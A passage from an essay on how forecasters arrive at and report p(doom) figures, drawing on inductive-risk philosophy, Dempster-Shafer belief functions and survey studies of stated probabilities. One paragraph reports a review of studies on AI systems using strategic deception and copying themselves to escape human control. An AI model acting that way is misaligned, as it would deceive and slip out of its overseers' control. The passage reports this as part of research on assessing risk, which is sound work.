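Jeffrey defended reporting probabilities with an example about polio vaccine. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet to give it to pet monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both, and applying the doctor's stricter standard would give the vet the wrong advice. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide. He replied to Rudner that scientists should no more accept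 hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey's example also gives a good reason to keep caution out of p(doom). The same number in a newspaper may reach a politician considering a treaty, a student choosing a career and an investor. Understating the danger has different consequences for each of them, so no single value of *k* suits them all. If the number already includes caution, readers who add their own count it twice. *Mitigating epistemic risk* (2021) recounts a related problem that Gabriele Contessa calls "precautionary cascades".

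But the scientist in Jeffrey's example needs a single probability to give. Parker reports Winsberg's remark that doubts about the accuracy of a stated probability would not trouble Jeffrey, because he held that people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets can reveal. A speaker whose probability ranges from 1% to 30% can agree with everything Jeffrey says about the vet and the doctor and still not know which number to give them.

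### Required formats and hedged reports

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by arguing that advisers have to translate their beliefs into the format policymakers expect. If a belief does not fit that format exactly, the adviser has to choose how to misrepresent it, and the consequences of error bear on that choice.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, provides such a format. On the scale that Parker reproduces, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66% and "likely" means 66% to 100%. If an adviser's range is 55% to 80%, neither phrase fits, and the adviser risks understating the probability with the first or overstating it with the second.

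Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientific advisers can avoid value judgments by making weaker claims. The argument he opposes starts from the premise that scientists must give plain answers, such as whether dioxins cause cancer. When the evidence is incomplete, a scientist who gives a plain answer must decide what chance of error to accept, a value judgment that the evidence does not settle. Betz replies that scientists don't have to give plain answers. They can report a range, list what is possible or state what follows from an assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns. He cites IPCC guidance under which authors may give a full probability distribution when they know enough, but only an order of magnitude when they know less.

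Heather Douglas had already objected, in a passage that Betz quotes, that a statement of uncertainty is itself uncertain. In her view, judging that the remaining doubt doesn't matter is a moral judgement. A speaker who gives a range of 1% to 30% has decided that 40% is not worth including. Betz would tell the speaker to widen the range until nobody could reasonably doubt it. For AI, that might mean a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, from which listeners would learn almost nothing. Betz accepts that advisers may sometimes have to admit complete ignorance.

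Parker argues more modestly that coarser reports weaken the influence of values without necessarily removing it. Her point concerns choices in building climate models, but it also applies to p(doom). A speaker whose range is 1% to 30% can call catastrophe "unlikely", which means 0% to 33% on the IPCC scale. Changing the speaker's *k* from 9 to 1/9 moves the single number from 27.1% to 3.9% but doesn't change the word.

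### When only one number is allowed

Betz's reply fails when a survey form accepts only a single percentage, because the speaker cannot hedge. He concedes that the case against him is "very strong and convincing" if scientists have to give plain answers. Jeffrey's reply holds for speakers who have one credence, even if they reached it by averaging, as long as they report it faithfully. For speakers who have only a range, Steele's point about formats holds, and they have to pick the number on some basis other than the evidence.

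Something other than caution may determine which number a speaker states. Betz observes that a scientist who faces a free choice could roll a die, and that it would be hard to say which values she had adopted by doing so. Reporting the midpoint raises the same doubt. The formula gives 15.5% when both mistakes are equally bad, but a speaker who habitually chooses the midpoint may never have considered how bad either mistake would be.

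Douglas argues that scientists' mistakes can do serious harm because people treat scientists as authorities, so scientists have a moral responsibility to consider that harm rather than choose arbitrarily. A speaker who accepts this could lean towards the high end of the range for fear of leaving people unprepared, or towards the low end for fear of causing needless panic. But the speaker would still face Jeffrey's problem that different listeners stand to lose different things.

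Even if Douglas is right about what speakers ought to do, many may not do it. Rudner claimed only that accepting a hypothesis logically involves a value judgement. He wrote that whether working scientists consciously make such judgements is a question for psychology and sociology, and that nobody could settle it by reasoning alone. Whether people consciously make them when they state a p(doom) is also an empirical question.

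## Numbers that state what the evidence supports or cannot exclude

A speaker can also give a number from one end of a range without thinking about the consequences of being wrong. Someone who takes "What is your p(doom)?" to mean "How strong is the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe?" may give a low number, because no such catastrophe has happened. Someone who takes it to mean "Can you rule a catastrophe out?" may give a high one. The two could agree completely about the evidence, and neither would have adjusted their number out of caution.

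In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suspects that imprecise terms explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He uses Dempster-Shafer theory to handle the answers.

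### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll then have three different answers.

| Quantity | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| Plausibility | How far does the evidence leave a star possible? | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly lack a star |
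| Probability | How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

Lohn capitalizes Belief, which distinguishes it from belief in the ordinary sense. A credence of 1/6 in a star would imply a credence of 5/6 in a blank, but a Belief of 1/6 in a star does not imply a Belief of 5/6 in a blank, because the three hidden sides support neither result. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, so the jury has a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness tells the jury nothing either way.

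Lohn records a person's view of the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance] = [C, N, I]

Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or 1 minus the certainty against. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Someone whose triplet for an AI catastrophe is [0.01, 0.70, 0.29] could say 1% when asked about the evidence for it and 30% (0.01 + 0.29) when asked whether it can be ruled out.

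### Two groups with the same Belief

To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn divides the certainty for by the certainty for and against together:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. He applies the formula to estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from two groups of forecasters. The sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%, 250 times as high.

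Lohn shows that the groups could nevertheless have the same Belief. The formula gives 0.1% if the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and 25% if the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, 0.05%, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

He presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and nobody asked either group for a triplet. The groups' reasons suggest to him that their Beliefs differ. The concerned group thought it important that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

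### How the formula treats ignorance

Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, which has the same effect as dividing it between the two outcomes in proportion to the known evidence. For the die, this means assuming that one of the three hidden sides has a star because one of the three visible sides does. This assumption is reasonable if you saw three sides at random.

The formula is much less reasonable for the concerned group, whose triplet contains 99.8% ignorance. It assumes that everything they don't know would divide one to three between evidence for and against, like the 0.2% that they do know. Moving a tenth of a percentage point from the evidence against to the evidence for would change the triplet to [0.0015, 0.0005, 0.998] and raise the probability from 25% to 75%. A person with 0.1% certainty for, none against and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 100%.

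In a footnote, Lohn likens ignorance to a uniform prior, which is a starting probability of 50% for each outcome. But someone who starts at 50% and learns almost nothing should stay near 50%. A simple way to respect this is to give half the ignorance to each outcome:

p = C + I/2

The die then has a 5/12 chance of showing a star. The sceptics' probability becomes about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold.

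The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) gives another conversion in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. He treats the Plausibility of each outcome as a measure of how well that outcome fits the evidence, and uses it to update a starting probability. If the starting probability of a star is 50%, the updated probability is 4/6 divided by the sum of 4/6 and 5/6, or 4/9.

| | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Equal split | Pearl's conversion from 50% |
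|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Lohn's broader point still holds under the changed formula. With an equal split, both groups can share a Belief of 0.05% while the sceptics state a probability of 0.1% and the concerned group states 25%, if the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The sceptics must then be almost certain that no catastrophe will happen, whereas in Lohn's version they can be half ignorant.

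*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) traces the equal split to Philippe Smets, who called the result a pignistic probability and meant it for making decisions. Its weakness is that the result depends on how a person lists the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster counts three: AI systems seize control, people cause a disaster with AI, or no catastrophe happens. Catastrophe now gets two thirds of the ignorance, and the same triplets give about 33% for the sceptics and 67% for the concerned group. Denœux cites a proof by Nic Wilson that dividing the outcomes more finely in different ways can produce results anywhere between the pessimistic and optimistic extremes. Someone who always splits ignorance equally could therefore state a number near either extreme without considering the stakes.

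### Pearl's objections

Pearl doubts that Belief is the right quantity to act on. He interprets it as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far below the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit usually wants to know how likely it is that a part is faulty, but Belief measures how likely it is that only a fault in that part could explain the problem. A politician deciding how to prepare for an AI catastrophe similarly needs to know how likely one is, even if nobody can prove that it will happen.

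Pearl illustrates the danger with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells Paul the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin guarantees a win and his Belief rises to 50%. A person who acted on Belief might therefore pay Mary for information that cannot improve the odds.

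In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer replied that Pearl assumes the probability of a claim exists. Shafer thinks the evidence sometimes gives people no convincing way to construct one, and that Belief is useful in those cases. He also pointed out that ranges of probabilities can violate the principle behind the sandwich story too, so the story is no reason to prefer a credal range to a triplet.

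Pearl also argues that the gap between Belief and Plausibility does not measure ignorance, although Lohn attributes it to ignorance. Pearl's example is a puzzle about three prisoners, each with a one-third chance of being the guilty one. A jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. Nobody knows how the jailer would choose whom to name if the first prisoner were guilty, so the first prisoner's chance of guilt could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Yet Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way to combine evidence, gives 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so the gap disappears even though nobody has learned how the jailer would choose. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl wrote that most of the specialists who discussed his paper agreed that the theory does not represent ignorance as an interval of possible probabilities.

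Lohn partly accepts this, warning that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines experts who disagree. A speaker's Belief and Plausibility may therefore differ from the ends of their credal range.

### How well this reading fits stated numbers

Even if Pearl is right that people should not act on Belief, they might still report it, and Pearl himself noticed that they seem to. Someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" is describing an amount of support for B. The speaker expects the listener to become more confident in B, although a 20% probability would be a reason to doubt it. Lohn cites this passage and suggests that some experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with 0.25 supporting catastrophe, nothing against it, and 0.75 unknown. This is an observation about how people talk, which neither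 Pearl nor Lohn tested on forecasts.

Strict standards of evidence could also produce very low numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism. People who accept this may refuse to give a p(doom). If a survey required a number, they might enter one near zero to indicate that no evidence meets their standard, even if they were not close to certain that AI is safe.

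The high end is harder to explain this way. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates the question of existential risk from AI. If so, the Plausibility of catastrophe should be close to 100%, as it is for his concerned group. A person who states a p(doom) of 10% and means Plausibility would have to be 90% certain that no catastrophe will happen, which is strange for anyone who thinks the evidence is thin. Lohn similarly finds the 25% estimate very high for an existential risk but not especially high for the Plausibility of something so uncertain.

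The word "plausible" can also mislead, because researchers use it in conflicting ways. In Lohn's terms, an event is highly plausible if there is no good evidence against it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the word to describe the strength and direction of the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They chose "weakly" mainly because the experiments were artificial, not because the systems proved safe. They say the label is not a probability and does not mean the risk is unlikely, so a reader who turned it into a low p(doom) would misunderstand them.

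Lohn admits that his approach leaves the main difficulty in place, because experts who give a triplet are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". He thinks their answers might be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, which analysts have had more practice giving. The rules for combining experts' answers also give very different results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 4% under Dempster's rule and 3% under a variant. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and says that ordinary probability may turn out to be the best tool.

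### Telling evidence from caution

Readers cannot tell from a single stated number whether the speaker is describing the evidence or being cautious. The person with the triplet [0.01, 0.70, 0.29] might say 30% because the evidence cannot exclude a probability that high. A maxmin follower with a credal range of 1% to 30% would also act on 30%. Denœux describes a version of Hurwicz's rule for triplets that gives a harmful event a decision weight of C + αI. In this example, the weight is 1% when α is 0, which equals Belief, and 30% when α is 1, which equals Plausibility.

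Lohn's two extra questions would help. If someone states a p(doom) of 30%, is 70% certain there will be no catastrophe, and puts the evidence for one at only 1%, the stated number matches Plausibility. But a cautious person might also adjust their answers to these questions, so it would be better to vary the stakes and see whether the stated number changes.

One way is to replace the harm with a benefit that rests on equally strong evidence. A person who reports Plausibility would still say 30%, while a maxmin follower who reported a decision weight would drop to 1%. Another way is to make the harm worse, as psychologists have done in experiments on other risks. If the greater harm makes understating the danger worse relative to overstating it, a speaker who weighs the two mistakes would raise the number. A speaker with a fixed alpha would not change it, so the comparison can reveal concern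 about the consequences of errors but may miss a general dislike of ambiguity.

The evidence has to stay the same throughout, so researchers could not ask about extinction and then about a lesser disaster, which are different events with different evidence. They could describe one AI failure that cuts off a town's electricity, and tell some people that the hospital has a generator and others that it has none. A speaker with one precise credence should give the same number in both versions, and so should a speaker who reports what the evidence supports or cannot exclude.

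## Surveys and experiments on which part of their range people report

Researchers have studied how people turn uncertain beliefs about dementia, the economy or pollution into single numbers. In some studies, participants gave both a number and a range, which shows where in the range the number fell. In others, participants compared an uncertain risk with a known one. These comparisons reveal a decision weight, meaning how much the uncertain risk counts in a person's choice, rather than a stated probability.

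People may report a number from the bad end of their range, as the pessimistic version of the hypothesis predicts, or from the good end. They may also report a number closer to 50%, whether they fear the event or welcome it. This pull towards 50% is easy to mistake for caution, because both raise the stated probability of an unlikely disaster. The table shows which way each pattern would move a number from the middle of the range.

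| Event and credal range | Lean to the bad end | Lean to the good end | Drift towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad event, 1% to 30% | up | down | up |
| Bad event, 70% to 99% | up | down | down |
| Good event, 1% to 30% | down | up | up |
| Good event, 70% to 99% | down | up | down |

Someone whose range for AI catastrophe is 1% to 30% falls in the top row, where caution and drift explain a high answer equally well. Evidence about disasters people think likely, or benefits they think unlikely, is therefore especially useful for telling the two apart.

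### Dementia risk among older Americans

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, studied how Americans aged 50 and over judge their own risk of dementia. They added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey, and analysed the answers of 1,255 people without a dementia diagnosis. Interviewers first asked people for the percent chance that they would ever develop dementia, then asked whether that answer was exact or was rounded or approximate. People who said they had rounded or approximated could answer again, this time with a range if they wished.

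About 35% of respondents called their first answer exact. Another 14% had rounded but gave a single number again the second time. The largest group, 46.5%, gave a range, including 6.5% who did so in their first answer, though the question asked for a number. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and about one in ten ranges spanned 80 points or more.

So nearly half of these people had the kind of belief that the hypothesis about p(doom) assumes. The true share could be higher, because interviewers never offered a range to people who called their first answer exact. It could also be lower, if the offer prompted some people to invent a range. But the ranges seem to reflect missing information. When people were told to suppose they knew whether they would get dementia, only 17% to 27% gave a range for their chances of entering a nursing home or buying long-term care insurance. The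 journal version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), confirms both the "nearly half" and the large fall in the share giving ranges.

For 442 people, the researchers could compare a first number with a later range:

| Where the first number fell | Share of people |
|---|---|
| At the midpoint of the range | 11% |
| Elsewhere inside the range | 58% |
| Outside it, by up to 5 points | 4% |
| Outside it, by 6 to 10 points | 12% |
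| Outside it, by more than 10 points | 15% |

Few people reported the midpoint of their range, so most do not follow the simplest convention for avoiding caution. Thirty-one percent gave a number and, moments later, a range that excluded it. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis, which requires speakers to find their stated number credible.

The order of the questions may explain part of this. Of the 78 people who gave a range first and a single number afterwards, 91% chose a number inside the range. People who give a journalist their p(doom) have usually not just stated a range, so their situation is closer to that of the 442.

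### Caution or drift

The averages look like caution at first. The ranges ran on average from 15.6% to 45.8%, and the group's first answers averaged 34.8%, which is 63% of the way from the low end to the high end. Dementia is a bad outcome, so the answers lean towards the bad end. Someone following the alpha-maxmin rule with an alpha of 0.63 would also answer at that point in the range.

However, answers also fell among people who reported no range. Those who rounded and then settled on a single number averaged 37.2% on the first try and 33.7% on the second, a drop of 3.5 points. Among people with ranges, the first answers were about four points above the middle of the average range. A choice between the ends of a range cannot explain the drop among people who reported no range, and whatever caused that drop could also explain most of the four-point gap.

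The first answers also depended on where the range lay. These are the results for some of the ranges that Giustinelli and colleagues tabulate:

| Range given on the second try | People | Midpoint | Average first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 120 | 10% | 20.8% |
| 20% to 30% | 19 | 25% | 29.7% |
| 30% to 40% | 63 | 35% | 43.3% |
| 40% to 60% | 8 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 50% to 60% | 9 | 55% | 59.4% |
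| 80% to 100% | 10 | 90% | 62% |

People with low ranges had first given answers that were too high, while people with the highest range had first given answers 28 points below its midpoint. This fits a drift towards 50%. Caution would have raised the second group's answers towards 100%, since a high chance of dementia is the bad end of the scale for them too. The nine people with a range of 50% to 60% are a small exception, because their first answers were near the top of that range, which fits caution but not drift.

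People with a single number in mind show much the same pattern. Those who settled on 20% had first said 24.6% on average, and those who settled on 80% had first said 62.1%. The second group had only 12 members, but caution seems unlikely to explain why they first understated their risk by 18 points.

The reason answers drift is less clear. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin suggested in 1999 that some people say 50% to mean they have no idea. If so, people whose first answer was 50% should have had unusually vague beliefs. But Giustinelli and colleagues found that 48% of these people then gave a range, compared with 46% of the whole sample, and that their median range was the usual 20 points wide. Answers of zero weren't especially vague either, since 73% of the people who gave one called it exact.

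Random error could produce a similar pattern. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the person's true belief, which they call a working assumption. If second answers also contain error, some will be extreme by chance, and the same people's first answers will tend to be less extreme. Those first answers would be shifted towards the average answer, here about a third, rather than towards 50%.

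The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. To explain what a range was, interviewers gave the examples "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent". Of the 442 people, 193 gave one of these three ranges. A person who first said 25% and then picked "less than 20 percent" because it was a close example would appear to have overstated the risk at first, without having changed their mind. A survey that asks AI researchers for a range should avoid suggesting specific ranges.

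### A model that combines drift and attitude

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed in 1985 that people judge an ambiguous probability by starting from one estimate and imagining how it might be wrong. They imagine higher values and lower values, and adjust the estimate towards whichever carry more weight. The judged probability is

S = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

Here *p* is the starting estimate, and θ (theta) measures how ambiguous the matter seems, from 0 to 1. The distance from the estimate up to 1 is 1 − *p*, and the distance down to 0 is *p*. The exponent β (beta) describes the person's attitude. When β = 1, the person gives these distances equal weight. A β above 1 reduces the weight on lower values, and a β below 1 increases it.

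With θ at 0.2, the model gives these judgements:

| Starting estimate | β = 0.5 (dwells on lower values) | β = 1 | β = 2 (dwells on higher values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 26% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 73% | 74% | 75.8% |

Even a person who dwells on lower values raises their estimate from 10% to about 22%, because there is more room above 10% than below it. At a starting estimate of 10%, the two attitudes differ by only six points, while ambiguity alone adds 16 points for someone who leans neither way.

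If this model describes how people arrive at a p(doom), someone could start at 10% and say 26% without being cautious. Caution would be easiest to detect near 50%, where the model predicts no movement for a person who favours neither higher nor lower values. The nine people in the dementia survey with a range of 50% to 60% are close to that point and did favour higher values, but nine people are too few to support a conclusion.

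The model also starts from a single estimate, so it doesn't require a range of equally credible probabilities. Someone could adjust their best guess for ambiguity and report the result as a sincere credence.

### Economic forecasters

Professional forecasters of the American economy lean towards good news. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) examined 3,173 forecasts that 116 people made between 1992 and 2004 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each forecast contained a single prediction of growth or inflation for the current year and probabilities for ten intervals, such as growth of 2% to 3%.

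The probabilities show roughly where the forecaster's average lies. Suppose a forecaster gives inflation a 20% chance of falling between 0% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 2%, 30% between 2% and 3%, 20% between 3% and 4%, and 10% between 4% and 5%. The average must lie between 1.8%, which places all the probability at the bottom of each interval, and 2.8%, which places it all at the top. A single prediction of 1.5% would be below any average consistent with these probabilities.

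Depending on the quarter, 82% to 94% of growth predictions and 82% to 89% of inflation predictions fell within the limits, so they could have been the forecaster's average. Among predictions outside the limits, 73% of those for growth were too high and 94% of those for inflation were too low, and both errors make the economy look better. Over the whole sample, about one in ten growth predictions and one in seven inflation predictions were too favourable to match the forecaster's own probabilities. The journal version, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), also describes most predictions as close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution and the rest as tending to be favourable.

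Individual forecasters tended to fall outside the limits in the same direction repeatedly. Of those whose growth prediction was above the limits in one quarter, 25% were above them again in the next, compared with 9% of those who had been within the limits. Three years later, the figures were 26% and 7%. For inflation, 33% of forecasters who had been below the limits were below them again a quarter later, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, the gap had narrowed, with figures of 17% and 9%.

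More uncertain forecasters also tended to give single predictions further from the centre of their distributions. Engelberg and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of probabilities and measured the distance between the single prediction and the curve's median. The correlation between this distance and the width of the distribution was 0.25 for growth and 0.29 for inflation. A person who always reports the same favourable position in a distribution, such as the 90th percentile, would show this pattern. Someone who reports a fixed position in a credal range would too, because the same alpha moves the number further from the centre when the range is wide.

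These results measure reports rather than choices. Drift towards 50% cannot explain them, because growth and inflation are quantities, not probabilities. For the same reason, they are only indirect evidence about p(doom). A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of growth between 2% and 3% has stated a precise probability for a range of outcomes, whereas a credal range for AI catastrophe is a range of probabilities for one outcome. The results are still relevant because they show that experts who hold a whole distribution can differ persistently in the single number they take from it.

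Engelberg and colleagues don't know why the predictions lean towards good news. Concern for reputation seems an unlikely reason, since the published data do not identify the forecasters. Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, notes that forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank and the Bank of England mostly lean the same way, but he attributes the mismatch to flaws in the probabilities. The single predictions were more accurate than the averages calculated from the probabilities. Forecasters also revised their single predictions over the year largely in line with a model of sensible learning, which the averages fitted poorly.

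On this account, a forecaster may keep the headline number up to date but take less care over the ten probabilities. The headline number would then better reflect the forecaster's belief, and the apparent optimism could come from a carelessly drawn distribution. The same doubt applies to any comparison between a p(doom) and a range. If a researcher says 10% and then gives a range of 10% to 60% without much thought, the range may reflect their belief less accurately than the 10% does.

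### Two studies that disagree

The clearest signs that people lean toward the high end of a range of risk estimates come from experiments in which they chose between risks. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Answering questions on a computer, each person imagined moving to one of two areas where pollution caused a nerve disease. Two studies had given different estimates of the risk in Area A, while the risk in Area B was known. The computer adjusted the risk in Area B until the person found the two areas equally attractive.

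The final figure for Area B resembles a matching probability, except that the outcome is a disease rather than a prize. A matching probability is the known chance of a prize that a person finds as good as a bet on an uncertain event. Someone who gave both studies equal weight would settle on the midpoint, which was 175 cases per million in both versions. When the studies gave 150 and 200 cases, the average answer was 178. When they gave 110 and 240, the average was 191, and 13 of the 58 people who saw that version behaved like maxmin followers, judging the uncertain risk to be as bad as a known risk of 240. The median answer was 180, close to the midpoint.

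Reversing the order of the two studies changed the result. In some versions, the computer also identified the more recent study. The last column of the table gives the alpha that would produce each average answer, assuming the range runs from 110 to 240.

| Estimates in the order shown | Second study described as later? | People | Average answer | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 240 | no | 58 | 191 | 0.62 |
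| 240, 110 | no | 29 | 170 | 0.46 |
| 110, 240 | yes | 94 | 197 | 0.67 |
| 240, 110 | yes | 74 | 159 | 0.38 |

People gave more weight to whichever study came second, even when nobody had said it was newer and better, which would have justified the extra weight. Averaging the two orders cancels this effect and leaves an alpha of about 0.54 without dates and 0.53 with them. Both are slightly pessimistic, but with groups this small neither is clearly different from one half. They are close to the alphas just above one half that Dembo and colleagues found with tokens and accounts.

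The extreme answers also followed the order of the studies. About 24% of people exactly matched the later study's figure, whether it was the high one (23 of 94 people) or the low one (18 of 74). Most of these people apparently trusted the newer study and ignored the other, which has little to do with fearing the worst. When the studies had no dates, 22% matched the high figure and 14% matched the low one, but only four people gave the low figure.

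Another version gives better evidence of pessimism. People learned the average result from studies of the risk of lymph cancer, 130 cases per million, and the highest and lowest results. The results ranged from 125 to 155 for one group and from 105 to 135 for the other. The first group's average answer was significantly higher than the second's, which stayed at 130. So people reacted to a study much worse than the average, but hardly at all to one much better. Viscusi and colleagues conclude that people worry about the worst case more than about uncertainty as such.

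Drift towards 50% does not plausibly explain the result here. Nobody had to name a percentage, and both areas had risks of a few hundred cases per million at most. If people exaggerate tiny probabilities, they should exaggerate both areas' risks about equally, so the comparison should hardly change.

### Whether a matched risk is a belief

The experiment measured which known risk people would accept in exchange for the uncertain one, and did not ask how likely they thought the disease was. *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) used the same method in a later survey about air pollution and cancer, and attributed the conflicting studies to scientists from government or from the polluting industry. People gave too much weight to the high estimate whichever side it came from, particularly when the experts disagreed. Smokers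 did so less than non-smokers.

Viscusi and colleagues interpret the matched risk as the person's belief, and they give a derivation. Let *U* be the utility of staying healthy and *V* the utility of getting cancer. Let *S* be the person's probability of cancer in the uncertain area and *R* the known probability in the other. If the person finds the areas equally good, then

(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV

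The utilities cancel, which leaves R = S. The known risk therefore equals the person's belief, however terrible cancer seems.

This works if the person has one probability, *S*, and maximises expected utility. For a person with a credal range and an alpha, *R* equals the decision weight by the same algebra, and that weight mixes caution with belief. So people who favour the high estimate may believe the more alarming scientists, perhaps because they suspect that the others play risks down, or they may have no particular belief about which scientists are right and prefer to be safe.

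People may also respond differently to conflicting sources than to a range of their own. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) describes two experiments that compared advisers who disagreed with advisers who all gave the same imprecise answer. Although the information was equivalent, people processed it differently when some of the disagreeing advisers expressed certainty, and gave those advisers extra weight. A member of the public who hears one AI researcher say 1% and another say 30% is in a similar situation. A researcher who privately finds everything from 1% to 30% credible has no conflicting advisers to weigh, and may lean less towards either end.

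### What people would pay when unsure

People's stated willingness to pay for safety shows a similar lean. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans what they would pay each year to remove chemicals from their drinking water or its containers. One survey asked 2,797 people about bisphenol-A, a chemical in some plastic bottles, and another asked 812 people about the weed killer atrazine. The surveys also recorded whether people thought the chemical put them at risk.

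| Chemical | Thought they were at risk | Not sure | Thought they were not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol-A | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | $229 | $168 | $83 |

If unsure people put their chance of being at risk at one half, their figure should lie about halfway between the other two. For bisphenol-A it lies 79% of the way towards the figure for people who thought they were at risk, and for atrazine 58%. Unsure people seem to act as though they were more likely to be at risk than not.

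But these are different people, and those who are unsure may care more about health or have more money. They may also think exposure is more likely than not, in which case expected utility would explain why they pay more than the halfway amount. The surveys recorded hypothetical payments, not stated probabilities, so they support only the claim that people lean toward the bad end of their range when making choices.

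Some evidence suggests that familiarity reduces such payments. In a survey of 4,462 people about traces of prescription drugs in drinking water, those who answered after more press coverage were less willing to pay $100 or more. Viscusi and colleagues think the coverage made the risk less ambiguous and less alarming, but they acknowledge that coverage could have the opposite effect, depending on what it contains.

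### Stated beliefs after conflicting forecasts

The lean toward one end of the range is harder to find when people state a belief. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, studied how 608 economics students revised their expectations about the climate. Each student saw a graph of past regional temperatures, then marked a best guess for the 2011–2020 average on a drawing of a thermometer. On a second thermometer, the student marked high and low guesses, set so that the truth had only a 5% chance of lying outside them.

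The student then broke a seal on the booklet and saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups. Cameron had invented 16 combinations of forecasts, so that those from one source varied independently of those from the other. Finally, the student marked a new best guess and a new pair of limits.

Cameron compared the revisions with a textbook rule for combining forecasts, which weights each forecast in proportion to its precision. The students did not follow the rule, but on average they were not what she calls alarmist learners, people who give outside information weights that add up to more than 100%. When the two sources disagreed widely, students relied more on their own first guess. Cameron calls this ambiguity aversion, although it differs from the preference for known chances in Ellsberg's urn. It need not make beliefs more pessimistic, because a student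 who began with a low forecast and relied on it would end up less worried than one who trusted the sources.

The absence of alarmist learning doesn't directly contradict the pollution experiments, because a student could give the outside sources a total weight below 100% and still give the warmer forecast more of it than the cooler one. The students stated a temperature, already had opinions and faced no choice, while the people in the mall chose where to live and knew only what the studies had found about each area. Any of these differences could also explain why the people in the mall leaned toward the bad end of the range and the students fell back on their prior opinions.

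The studies that found a lean towards the bad end mostly measured people's choices. When people reported numbers instead, they drifted towards 50% in the dementia survey and leaned towards good news in the economic forecasts. This difference is important for p(doom) because stating one is more like answering those surveys than making a choice.

### Whether worse outcomes seem more likely

None of these studies kept the evidence fixed and changed only how bad the outcome was. That comparison would test Weber's prediction that people shift their estimates away from the more serious error.

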